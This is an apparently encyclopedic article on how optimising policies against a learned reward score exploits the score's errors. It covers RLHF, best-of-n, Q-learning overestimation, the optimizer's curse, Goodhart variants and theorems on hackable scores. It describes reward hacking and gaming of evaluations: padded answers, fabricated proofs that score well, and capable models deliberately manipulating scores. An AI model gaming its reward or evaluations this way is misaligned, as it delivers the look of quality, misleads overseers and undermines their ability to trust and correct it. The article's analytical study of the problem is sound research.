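# How searching for policies with a learned score exploits the score's errors

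## How a learned score steers the search for a policy

A policy is a rule, program or model that chooses actions or produces outputs, such as a robot arm's controller or a chatbot. Engineers often improve a policy by searching, which means trying many variants of it, or many of its outputs, and building on whichever does best. The search needs a way to judge each candidate. When judging thousands of candidates would be too slow or expensive, engineers train a second model to predict the judgement. This model outputs a number called a learned score, and the search uses only that score to compare candidates.

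A learned score is sometimes wrong, and a search that favours high scores tends to find samples whose scores are too high. The score may then keep rising while real quality stalls or falls. Searching with a learned score is best known from chatbots, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and the scoring model is called a reward model.

### The loop

In each round of the search, the current policy produces a batch of samples, and the scoring model gives each sample a score. The search keeps the samples with the highest scores, or gives them more weight. It then uses those samples to update the policy or to decide where the next batch comes from.

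*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) studied what language models forget during such training. In each round, the language model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, the reward model scored them all, and the researchers trained the language model further on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. They repeated this until the score levelled off. Meta's engineers built the chat versions of Llama 2 in much the same way. According to *Llama 2* (2023), they used only this kind of round for the early versions, and later applied reinforcement learning to the model each round produced before sampling again.

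At a minute per answer, a person would need more than a thousand hours to judge one round of 65,536. Some samples take longer. The designers care about a sample's true value, meaning how good it is by their own standard, and judging that can take an expert. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give the examples of a physician who reviews a drafted clinical note and a lawyer who verifies a legal brief. Other standards are hard to write down. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the method's rise to such problems, where people can recognize a good answer but cannot give a formula for it.

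### Training a score on comparisons

People also find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book. So the training data are usually pairs of answers. The survey gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. Somebody asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One answered "Jacob Zuma", and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer.

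The standard way to turn such choices into a score is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every sample a score s and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scoring model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log P over the pairs. If the judge chose A and the model scores A higher by 1, −log P for that pair is 0.31. If the model instead scores B higher by 1, −log P is 1.31, and the next adjustment moves the two scores towards the right order.

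The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the result, and a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. To check the fit, engineers measure the held-out accuracy, which is the share of pairs kept out of training on which the score agrees with the label.

### One drawer, several uses of a score

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) had a simulated robot arm open a drawer. They first trained a starting policy for the search to imitate ten scripted demonstrations. They then recorded 100 more runs with varying amounts of random noise in the actions and took pairs of 50-step clips. In some experiments a deliberately fallible program labelled which clip in each pair went better, and in others Bakshi and Bose did so themselves, without knowing which clip was which. They used these labels to train a small Bradley-Terry network that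 scores each step, and a plan's score is the sum of its step scores. The planner draws 256 variations on what the starting policy would do over the next 20 steps, scores them, carries out one step and plans again.

The table shows the arithmetic for four plans instead of 256, using invented numbers. The four columns on the right give each plan's weight as the search favors high scores more strongly.

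| Plan | Learned score | True value | Score error | No search | Temperature 3 | Temperature 1 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 1 | +2 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Average learned score | | | | 1.50 | 1.90 | 2.49 | 3.00 |
| Average true value | | | | 1.25 | 1.41 | 1.44 | 1.00 |

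Best-of-n is the simplest way to use a score. It draws n samples, keeps the one with the highest score, and discards the rest. Here it keeps plan D.

Exponential weighting is softer than best-of-n and gives each plan a weight proportional to exp(score / temperature). A high temperature makes the weights more even. Lowering it shifts weight towards the higher-scoring plans, and as it approaches zero the top scorer gets all the weight, as in best-of-n. Bakshi and Bose call a temperature of 3 gentle search and 0.01 hard search. Their robot arm carries out the weighted average of the plans, whereas a chatbot would have to pick one answer. Search strength is how strongly a search favours high scores, and it increases with a lower temperature, more samples or more rounds of updates.

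Both of these methods leave the starting policy unchanged, and the arm needs the score every time it moves. A score can also be used to change the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, the scoring model rates the result, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour slightly more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in most early chatbot work, limits the size of each update so that the policy does not change abruptly. An evolutionary search has a similar effect without computing gradients. It makes many copies of the policy with small random changes to the parameters, scores what each copy does, and starts the next generation from the best ones. An arm trained in either way on the four plans above would learn to produce plan D by itself.

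These methods are closely related. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The policy that maximises the average score minus that penalty gives each output its starting probability times exp(score / temperature), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This is exponential weighting over everything the starting policy could produce. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that training ends at this policy. Real training only approximates it, but the simplification lets one set of formulas cover both a planner and a chatbot.

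### Score error and what reveals it

The score error is the learned score minus the true value, in the same units. Plan D has an error of +2 and plan C an error of −1. Comparisons don't determine a score's zero point, so computing an error requires first putting the true value on the score's scale. Errors do harm only when they differ between plans. As Bakshi and Bose note, an error that all the plans share changes none of the weights.

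In the bottom rows of the table, the average learned score rises at every step as the search gets stronger, from 1.50 to 3.00. The average true value rises from 1.25 to 1.44, then falls to 1.00, which is worse than with no search. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the learned score still rises while true value falls. Plan D is a false optimum because it has the highest learned score but not the highest true value.

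Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course that accompanies the textbook, distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, which is easy to confuse with it. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does badly on new ones even by the measure used in training. An over-optimised policy gets better scores on new data too, but a better score no longer means that the policy is closer to the goal.

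Finding this out requires a reference evaluation, a more accurate but usually harder to obtain measurement of true value, made separately from the learned score. For plan D, it might mean running the plan and recording a 1 where the score predicted a 3. For the clinical note, it is the judgment of the physician who reads it. Bakshi and Bose had an unusually good reference evaluation because their simulator computes the true reward exactly. They used it to grade every run, and also in place of the learned score to see how well the same planner could do with an error-free score.

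In the drawer task, the starting policy earned a true return of 898 without search and opened the drawer in all ten runs. Hard search with the perfect scorer raised the return to 1,090. With a score learned from 500 program-labelled pairs, gentle search earned 707 and opened the drawer in 18 of 20 runs, while hard search earned 504 and opened it in 11. The learned score's estimate of the runs rose sharply as the true return fell. Since the planner could improve on the starting policy when it used the perfect scorer, the learned score caused the drop in return.

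### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Since the search starts from a known policy, one can ask how far it has travelled. The most common measure is the KL distance, short for Kullback-Leibler. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the starting probability:

KL = sum over outputs of new × log(new / starting)

With natural logarithms, the distance is measured in nats. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. The usual penalty in RLHF, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) states in its standard form, is this distance times a constant that acts as the temperature.

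The chi-squared distance averages the squared relative change instead:

chi-squared = sum over outputs of starting × (new / starting − 1)²

Two cases show how the KL and chi-squared distances differ. In the first, the arm initially approaches the handle from the left half the time and from the right half the time, and after the search it approaches from the left in 90% of runs. The KL distance is 0.37 nats and the chi-squared distance is 0.64. In the second, the starting policy uses an odd grip once in a thousand runs, and the new policy uses it once in ten. The KL distance is again 0.37 nats, but the chi-squared distance is 9.8 because it squares the hundredfold increase in the grip's probability.

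This matters because a score is usually most accurate on the kind of output that the starting policy produces often. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives a bound on how well that accuracy carries over to a new policy. The guarantee weakens by a factor of 1 plus twice the chi-squared distance. This factor is about 2.3 for the arm that now favours the left and about 21 for the arm with the odd grip, although the two moves are equally large in KL distance.

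Researchers long used the formula log n − (n−1)/n for the KL distance between the best-of-n policy and the starting policy. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives this formula as an upper bound, along with a corresponding upper bound on the chi-squared distance, (n−1)²/(2n−1).

| n | KL distance, at most (nats) | Chi-squared distance, at most |
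|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.29 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.26 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 127 |

The KL figure grows with the logarithm of n, so going from 16 samples to 256 adds less than three nats. The chi-squared figure grows roughly as n/2. Both figures cover the whole procedure, including the random draw of samples. Once the four plans have been drawn, moving from equal weight on each to all the weight on plan D gives a KL of log 4, or 1.39 nats, which is larger than the whole procedure's KL for n = 4.

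Many papers treated the KL formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it can be far too high. If a policy has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, the search can at most produce the good output every time, which is a KL distance of log 2, or 0.69 nats. For n = 256, the formula gives 4.55. The formula is close to the true value when every output is so improbable that the n samples rarely include the same one twice. This is often true of long texts but often not of short answers. Mroueh proves that the formula is exact for scores that vary continuously, provided that no two outputs share a score.

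### Goodhart's law

This worry is older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put the idea in its popular form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

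Neither wording defines how much pressure is too much. In the four-plan table, the same score, with the same errors, helped somewhat at a temperature of 1 and did harm under best-of-4. Researchers who agree on every formula above still disagree about how far anyone can trust a search with an imperfect score, and about who or what checks it.

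## Why selecting and updating by an imperfect score favours its errors

All sides of that disagreement accept that choosing the option with the highest estimate favours overestimates, even when the estimates are right on average. The chosen option usually looks best partly because it is good and partly because its estimate is too high.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision analysts, who estimate the value of each of a client's options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Their simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. The analyst's estimates are independent and unbiased, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, but the recommended option returns zero, so the client should expect to be disappointed by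 0.85.

A client who chose an option before seeing the estimates would be pleasantly surprised as often as disappointed. The bias comes entirely from comparing all three estimates and choosing the largest. It grows with the number of options, but each added option increases it by less. The expected disappointment is 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For 30 it is about 2, according to a textbook passage in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post by Luke Muehlhauser.

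*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that doesn't depend on the normal distribution. It compares the option with the highest estimate (the pick) to the option with the highest true value (the best option). The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. So the gap, estimate minus true value, is at least as large for the pick as for the best option. Since the estimates are unbiased, the gap averages zero for the best option, so it must average zero or more for the pick.

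Expected disappointment is greatest when the three options have equal true values, because no option is better than the others. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. With −3, 0 and 3, it falls to 0.07. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) published after a reader found a mistake in their simulation. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, so it overstated how quickly the disappointment shrinks as the true values spread apart.

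Shared errors do less harm than independent ones. When two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount, independent errors make at least one estimate too high 75% of the time, and the analyst will pick one that is too high. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the disappointment averages zero. Bakshi and Bose describe the extreme case when they remark that, for their robot arm, an error common to all plans changes nothing.

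In these examples the curse makes the client expect too much but doesn't lead to a worse choice. It can also lead to a worse choice if some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes a game with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box holds 50 coins and is labelled accurately. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but random noise of up to about 20 coins in either direction has shifted their labels, which run from 36 to 60. A player who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins, five fewer than the first box holds.

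Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, a judgement of how good such options usually are, before comparing the options. This lowers high estimates, the noisiest the most. Ben-Haim points out that it is difficult to know which probability distributions to use.

### When half of the winner's score is error

Search is useful only when some candidates are better than others, so in the next case their true values vary. Each candidate's true value and score error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learned score is their sum.

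If a candidate has a score of 3, its true value and its error must have equal expected sizes, because they have the same distribution and contribute to the sum in the same way. They add up to 3, so the expected size of each is 1.5. The same goes for any score, including the highest of n, so on average half of the winner's score is error.

If the two parts vary by different amounts, the share of the score that is true value becomes

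variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51. The score here has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of 100 scores averages 2.51 × √2, or 3.55, of which 1.77 is true value. The last column of the table shows what a search with an error-free score would have found.

| n | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | True value with an error-free score |
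|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

As n grows, the score overstates the winner's value by more, but the winner keeps improving. When half of the winner's score is error, the search still gets 71% of the gain a perfect score would give. Even a very poor score, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3, helps. Only a tenth of the winner's score is then true value, but the highest-scoring of 100 candidates is still 0.79 better than a random one.

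In the table's case, halving every score would make the predictions correct on average, but the same candidate would still score highest and the search would still select it.

A widening gap between score and true value therefore does not by itself show that a search is doing damage. But this reassuring result depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that strong selection can be useless or harmful if very large errors are common enough.

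### How true value can fall

True value can fall even when the errors are small, if they occur in the wrong place. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a chatbot has three possible answers to a prompt. An answer's true value is the probability that it is acceptable. The learned score is 60% true value and 40% a spurious feature, which the training comparisons happened to reward but which doesn't make an answer acceptable.

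| Answer | Starting probability | True value | Spurious feature | Learned score | Score error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

This score looks good when tested on the starting policy's answers. Its correlation with true value is 0.88, and it correctly ranks answers 1 and 2, which make up 98% of the output. Its one serious mistake is scoring answer 3, the worst of the three, slightly above answer 1.

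Now apply exponential weighting to these answers. The inverse temperature is 1 divided by the temperature, so a higher number means a stronger search. The values below are large because the scores lie so close together. Gans proves that the weight ends up entirely on answer 3, which lowers the average true value from 0.743 to 0.4. Working out the steps in between gives this:

| Inverse temperature | Weight on answer 1 | Weight on answer 2 | Weight on answer 3 | Average score | Average true value |
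|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 30 | 0.918 | 0.014 | 0.068 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 160 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| 300 | 0.057 | 0.000 | 0.943 | 0.639 | 0.429 |

At first the search mostly moves weight from answer 2 to answer 1, because the gap between their scores is large. The score ranks these two answers correctly. Answer 3 starts out rare and scores only 0.02 higher than answer 1, so it takes over only when the search is much stronger. The average true value peaks at an inverse temperature of about 29 and drops below its starting level at about 121. Between 30 and 300, the average score rises by just 0.02, while the average true value halves.

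Best-of-n follows the same pattern. The average true value peaks at 0.844 with four samples, and from 19 samples on it is lower than with no search. With 100 samples, at least one is almost always a copy of answer 3, and the average falls to 0.466. In the Gaussian case, the best of 100 was far better than a random candidate. The two cases use the same method and number of samples but differ in where the errors lie.

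### The covariance rule

A short calculation shows when true value rises and when it falls. Under exponential weighting, a small increase in the inverse temperature raises the weight of every output that scores above the current average and lowers the weight of every output that scores below it:

rate of change of a weight = weight × (score − average score)

To find what this does to the average true value, multiply each change by the output's true value and add them up:

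slope of average true value = sum over outputs of weight × (score − average score) × true value

The sum on the right is the covariance of score and true value under the current weights. It is positive if outputs with above-average scores tend to have above-average true value, and negative if they tend to have below-average true value. True value rises while the covariance is positive, peaks when it reaches zero, and falls once it is negative.

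The same calculation works for any other quantity. For the score itself, the slope is the covariance of the score with itself, which is its variance. A variance cannot be negative, so the average score keeps rising until only outputs with the top score are left. And because the score is the sum of true value and error, its slope splits into two parts:

variance of score = covariance of score and true value + covariance of score and error

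Each gain in score is therefore the sum of a change in true value and a change in error. In the Gaussian example, the score's covariances with true value and with error both equal 1. They stay at 1 however strong the search becomes, because exponential weighting shifts a normal distribution without changing its spread, so half of each gain in score is always a gain in true value. In the three-answer example, the score's covariance with true value starts at +0.0097 but is −0.0025 by an inverse temperature of 160. At that point almost all the probability is on answers 1 and 3, and the one with the higher score has the lower true value.

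The covariance is calculated under the current weights, so it changes when they do. The correlation of 0.88 described only the starting policy's answers and therefore guaranteed an improvement only for the first small step. Two scores can agree on nearly everything the starting policy produces and still lead a strong search in opposite directions.

*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) applies the rule to the share of probability on "hard" outputs, where the score is unreliable. The slope of that share equals the covariance between being hard and scoring well. A higher temperature slows the drift towards hard outputs, but it cannot guarantee a reversal unless the designers have some information about which outputs are hard.

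A nearly identical rule covers best-of-n. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) treat n as continuous. Their formulas imply that the slope of average true value as n increases is the covariance of true value with the logarithm of the score's percentile. They also state a theorem that, for best-of-n and exponential weighting, average true value can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise then fall, or fall then rise.

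The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose four outputs have scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, true values of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and starting probabilities in the ratio 1 to 0.1 to 0.001 to 0.000001. At inverse temperatures of 0, 3.4, 5.7 and 8, the average true value is 0.09, 0.61, 0.39 and 0.75. It rises, falls and rises again as most of the weight moves from each output to the next. For exponential weighting, the claim does hold if true value changes direction at most once as the score increases. Gans's three answers meet that condition, but confirming it for a real chatbot would require knowing the true values.

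### How repeated updates add up

Everything described so far could happen in a single round of selection. Most searches run many rounds, each starting from the winners of the last, so they select more strongly than any single round does.

If an updated policy exactly reproduces the weighted outputs, the next round multiplies their probabilities by the same exponential factor again. Two rounds at an inverse temperature of 30 then equal one round at 60, and ten rounds equal one at 300. In Gans's example, the first round would raise average true value from 0.743 to 0.862, but nine more would lower it to 0.429. For best-of-n, the values of n multiply. Two rounds of best-of-32 are equivalent to choosing the best of 1,024 outputs, and three rounds to choosing the best of 32,768. These figures are idealised because real updates reproduce the selected outputs only roughly, but enough rounds of weak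 selection still amount to strong selection.

### When estimates learn from other estimates

Some algorithms also update the score, using its own predictions, and this gives errors another way to grow. The best-studied example is Q-learning, a method from 1989 that learns a value for every action in every situation, namely the total reward to expect after taking it. When the policy acts, the algorithm moves the estimate for that action towards

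reward received + discount × highest estimate in the next situation

The discount is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Taking the highest of several uncertain estimates is the same operation that causes the optimizer's curse. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this as a main reason Q-learning often failed with neural networks. They considered n equally good actions whose estimates have random errors spread evenly between −ε and +ε. The errors average zero, but the largest of them averages ε(n−1)/(n+1). With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.067 on average.

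This overestimate does not stay where it arose. It enters the estimate for the previous action, which may be the maximum in its own situation and so enter the estimate before that. Suppose that the actions are equally good in every situation and that each update adds fresh noise. With a discount of 0.95, the overestimate would then settle where

overestimate = 0.95 × (overestimate + 0.067)

which gives about 1.27. Errors that never exceeded 0.1 have built up to more than ten times that size.

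A uniform overestimate would not change the ranking of actions, but real overestimates vary from state to state. To reach a goal, the policy needs estimates that increase along the way, and with a discount near 1 the true values of neighbouring steps differ very little. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that if the goal is worth 1 and is 60 steps away, with five actions available at each step, Q-learning should be expected to fail unless the errors stay below 0.0094. When they trained a simulated robot to get round an obstacle to a goal, learning failed completely at a discount of 0.98. With one of the weaker networks, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no run could earn more than 1.

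Such noise can also arise without a neural network. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) ran Q-learning on roulette with a table of values, so the only noise came from the wheel. The player could walk away or choose among 170 bets, nearly all with an expected loss of about 5 cents on the dollar. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22, so a player who followed these values would keep betting and never walk away.

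Van Hasselt's solution, Double Q-learning, separates choosing an action from evaluating it. The algorithm keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and trains them on different experiences. To update A, it finds the action with the highest estimate in A but uses B's estimate of that action. This still favours actions that A overestimates, but B's errors don't influence the choice, so on average B gives the chosen action's true value. In roulette, Double Q-learning came close to the correct values much faster than Q-learning. It can underestimate the best action's value, because the action chosen using A may not be the best one, and B's estimate then reflects the value of a worse action.

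The method also worked on a larger scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) tested DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, on Atari video games and found that its estimates were consistently higher than the rewards its trained policies earned. In two games, the overestimates became extreme and scores dropped at the same time. Separating the choice of action from its evaluation made the estimates more accurate and raised scores on several games, which is good evidence that the overestimates had been hurting performance.

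This works only if the two sets of estimates have different errors. Using separate data for each set makes their random errors differ, but the sets may still share a systematic error. If judges tend to prefer longer answers regardless of quality, two scoring models trained on separate batches of their choices will both overrate length, so an answer that one model picks for its length will also score too high on the other.

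### Where the training data run out

A score can be wrong even when its training data contain no noise. In another experiment, van Hasselt and colleagues fitted curves to the values of ten equally good actions, using exact true values at a handful of situations and leaving out a different pair of neighbouring situations for each action. In almost every situation, the highest of the ten curves was above the true value. The overestimates were worse when the curves were flexible enough to pass through every training point, because they then strayed further from the truth between points.

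A search tends to move towards outputs that are scarce in the scoring model's training data. The model learns from samples of the starting policy or something close to it, so outputs that the policy rarely produces hardly appear in that data. The model will overrate some of them, and a strong search makes those common. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a traffic simulation in which the search found a policy that leaves cars standing on the on-ramp indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do that, and the correlation between score and true value that held for ordinary driving did not hold for this policy.

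Overrated outputs are easier to correct than underrated ones if the score is retrained on new samples whose true values have been measured, because the search itself produces the overrated outputs. In Gans's example, a strong search repeatedly produces answer 3. A few reference evaluations would show that its true value is 0.4. After its score was lowered to match, the next search would choose answer 1, the best of the three.

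Underrated outputs offer no such opportunity. Suppose a fourth answer had a true value of 1 and a score of 0.3. Any reasonably strong search would drive its probability towards zero. Evaluations of the search's samples would then not include it, so the error would remain through every round of correction. The designers would see no decline, because they would lose only an improvement they never knew was available.

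Ordinary Q-learning has part of this protection, because it acts in the real environment and observes the reward. If it overrates an action, it tries the action and gets worse results than it predicted, which lower the estimate. A search with a fixed learned score gets no such correction, because an overrated output receives the same wrong score however often the search produces it.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

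In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that optimising a measure can break its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They note that these often occur together.

In the regressional kind, selecting for a high score also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure as the goal plus a normally distributed error, as in the Gaussian example above. They consider this kind unavoidable, since the candidates that score highest on any inexact measure will be overrated. It is also the mildest kind, because in their model choosing a higher score still gives a better candidate on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat, because Bayesian corrections like Smith and Winkler's address it directly.

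Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds, as with Gans's three answers and the cars on the on-ramp. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The measure may be a simplification that was good enough over the range of its data, like the curves that strayed between training points, or the world may work differently at the extremes. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. In either case, data from the ordinary range may not reveal the problem, so designers will find extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart.

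The causal kind arises when somebody changes the measure and the change does not carry through to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates it with the length of a chatbot's answers. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a scoring model may learn to reward length. Selecting for the score then yields longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, this should look much like the regressional kind in experiments. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, the mistake would be regressional or extremal if a search only picked long answers from those the starting policy wrote. Training a policy to pad its answers would make the mistake causal, because it changes the measure directly. The worked examples above don't specify what causes what, although Gans's spurious feature would qualify as causal if a policy learned to add it to its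 answers.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with aims of its own. In the standard example, which may not be true, the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding them. The examples in this section are not adversarial, because the roulette estimates and the three answers have no aims, and a search finds their errors by selection alone. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded adversarial Goodhart on the grounds that the language models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a score deliberately. It warned that the regularities it had measured might not hold once models could do so.

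## The view that enough search defeats any fixed learned score

In Gans's example, a single overrated answer ruined an otherwise accurate score. Several theorists argue that a strong enough search will do harm with any imperfect score that stays fixed, even one with only small or unimportant errors.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give a general argument for this view in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. What people want depends on many features, and a score compresses them into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may score the same. A strong search then drifts towards whichever is easier to produce. They call this result inevitable, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that compression alone doesn't prove this, since a single number can rank the options for a particular task perfectly.

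### Scores that no change of policy can exploit

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked what would make a score safe for any search. They call a score hackable if at least one change of policy raises the score while lowering true value, and unhackable otherwise.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because any change that raises it adds at least one counted room and gives up at most the kitchen, which never leaves the owner worse off. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

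This robot has only eight policies to choose from. Unhackable scores become much rarer once policies can randomise, as a small example with three actions shows:

| Policy | Learned score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 2 | 1 |
| Always C | 3 | 3 |
| A or C, by coin toss | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The score and the true value both rank C above B and B above A. But switching from the coin toss to B raises the score from 1.5 to 2 and lowers the true value from 1.5 to 1, so the score is hackable.

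By true value, B is as good as a gamble that gives a one-in-three chance of C and otherwise A. By the score, B is as good as the same gamble with a two-in-three chance of C. For any chance between those two, the score and the true value disagree about whether B or the gamble is better. The only way to remove all of these disagreements is to lower B's score to 1, which makes the score identical to the true value.

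Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in tasks with many steps. If a search may use any randomised policy, any non-constant score that ranks policies differently from true value is hackable. The proof uses the fact that a policy's average return is a sum of rewards, weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains the result geometrically. If the score and the true value rise most steeply in different directions at some policy, a small change to that policy can raise one and lower the other. The paper extends the result to planners that have a perfect score but an imperfect model of how the world responds to their actions.

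Limiting the search to policies that score close to the maximum, or to policies that are almost deterministic, doesn't help. Both sets still contain a continuous range of small adjustments in every direction, and the proof relies only on that property. A chatbot's policies have it too, since the model gives every possible next word some probability.

Finite lists of policies are an exception. For these, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable score that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies do not all lie on one line.) However, an engineer who trains a score on comparisons can't choose its errors, so the existence of a harmless imperfect score doesn't mean that the trained one will be harmless.

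### Scores that leave something out

The harm from a hackable score might be small, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes conditions under which it has no limit. In the paper's model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the score covers only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the search can raise one only by lowering another.

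Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of these four quantities, but the score counts only revenue and engagement quality. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100.

If revenue and engagement, the two scored attributes, start at 1 each and diversity and well-being start at 7 each, the total is 16. As the search raises the scored attributes and the other two fall, the total rises to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 each and diversity and well-being reach 0.

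The loss is limited if diversity and well-being can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when an attribute omitted from the score can fall far enough, a search that maximizes the score will drive true value below any given level. This requires that further gains in the scored attributes eventually add less to true value than the resulting losses in the omitted attribute take away.

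As a smaller example, suppose two attributes, a and b, start at 0 and can take any values for which exp(a) + exp(b) is at most 2. The true value is a + b, but the score includes only a. Lowering b to −3 lets a rise to 0.67. Lowering b by another 7, to −10, lets a rise by only another 0.025, but a search that maximizes only a will still make that change.

If the two attributes always traded one for one, lowering b would leave the total unchanged, and the theorem would not apply. The unlimited loss also depends on the score ignoring b completely. If the score gave b 1% of its proper weight, the search would stop at b = −3.9, however far b could fall. The total would then be −3.2, still worse than the starting total of 0, but the loss would have a limit. A learned score may well give some weight to everything its judges noticed, so unlimited loss is a less natural prediction for a learned score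 than for a hand-written one.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply a similar argument to AI agents that use tools. They prove that an agent will put too little effort into any quality its evaluation omits. They also expect evaluations to omit more as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, ten tools create at least 55 qualities to evaluate, and 100 tools create at least 5,050.

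"Too little" here means less than the ideal amount, so an agent that falls short may still be much better than no agent. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy criticise theoretical work on AI risk for often using the best possible result as its standard. They propose calling a result harmful only if it is worse than deploying no agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows harm in this stricter sense, but Wang and Huang's does not.

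### How many bits a safe score needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), published earlier in the year by the same three researchers, argues that a safe score may need more information than anyone can supply. In the paper's setup, designers describe what they want in a message of limited length, such as a set of labelled comparisons. The score can contain no more information about true value than the message does, and it depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them. A highly capable agent then learns how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest average score.

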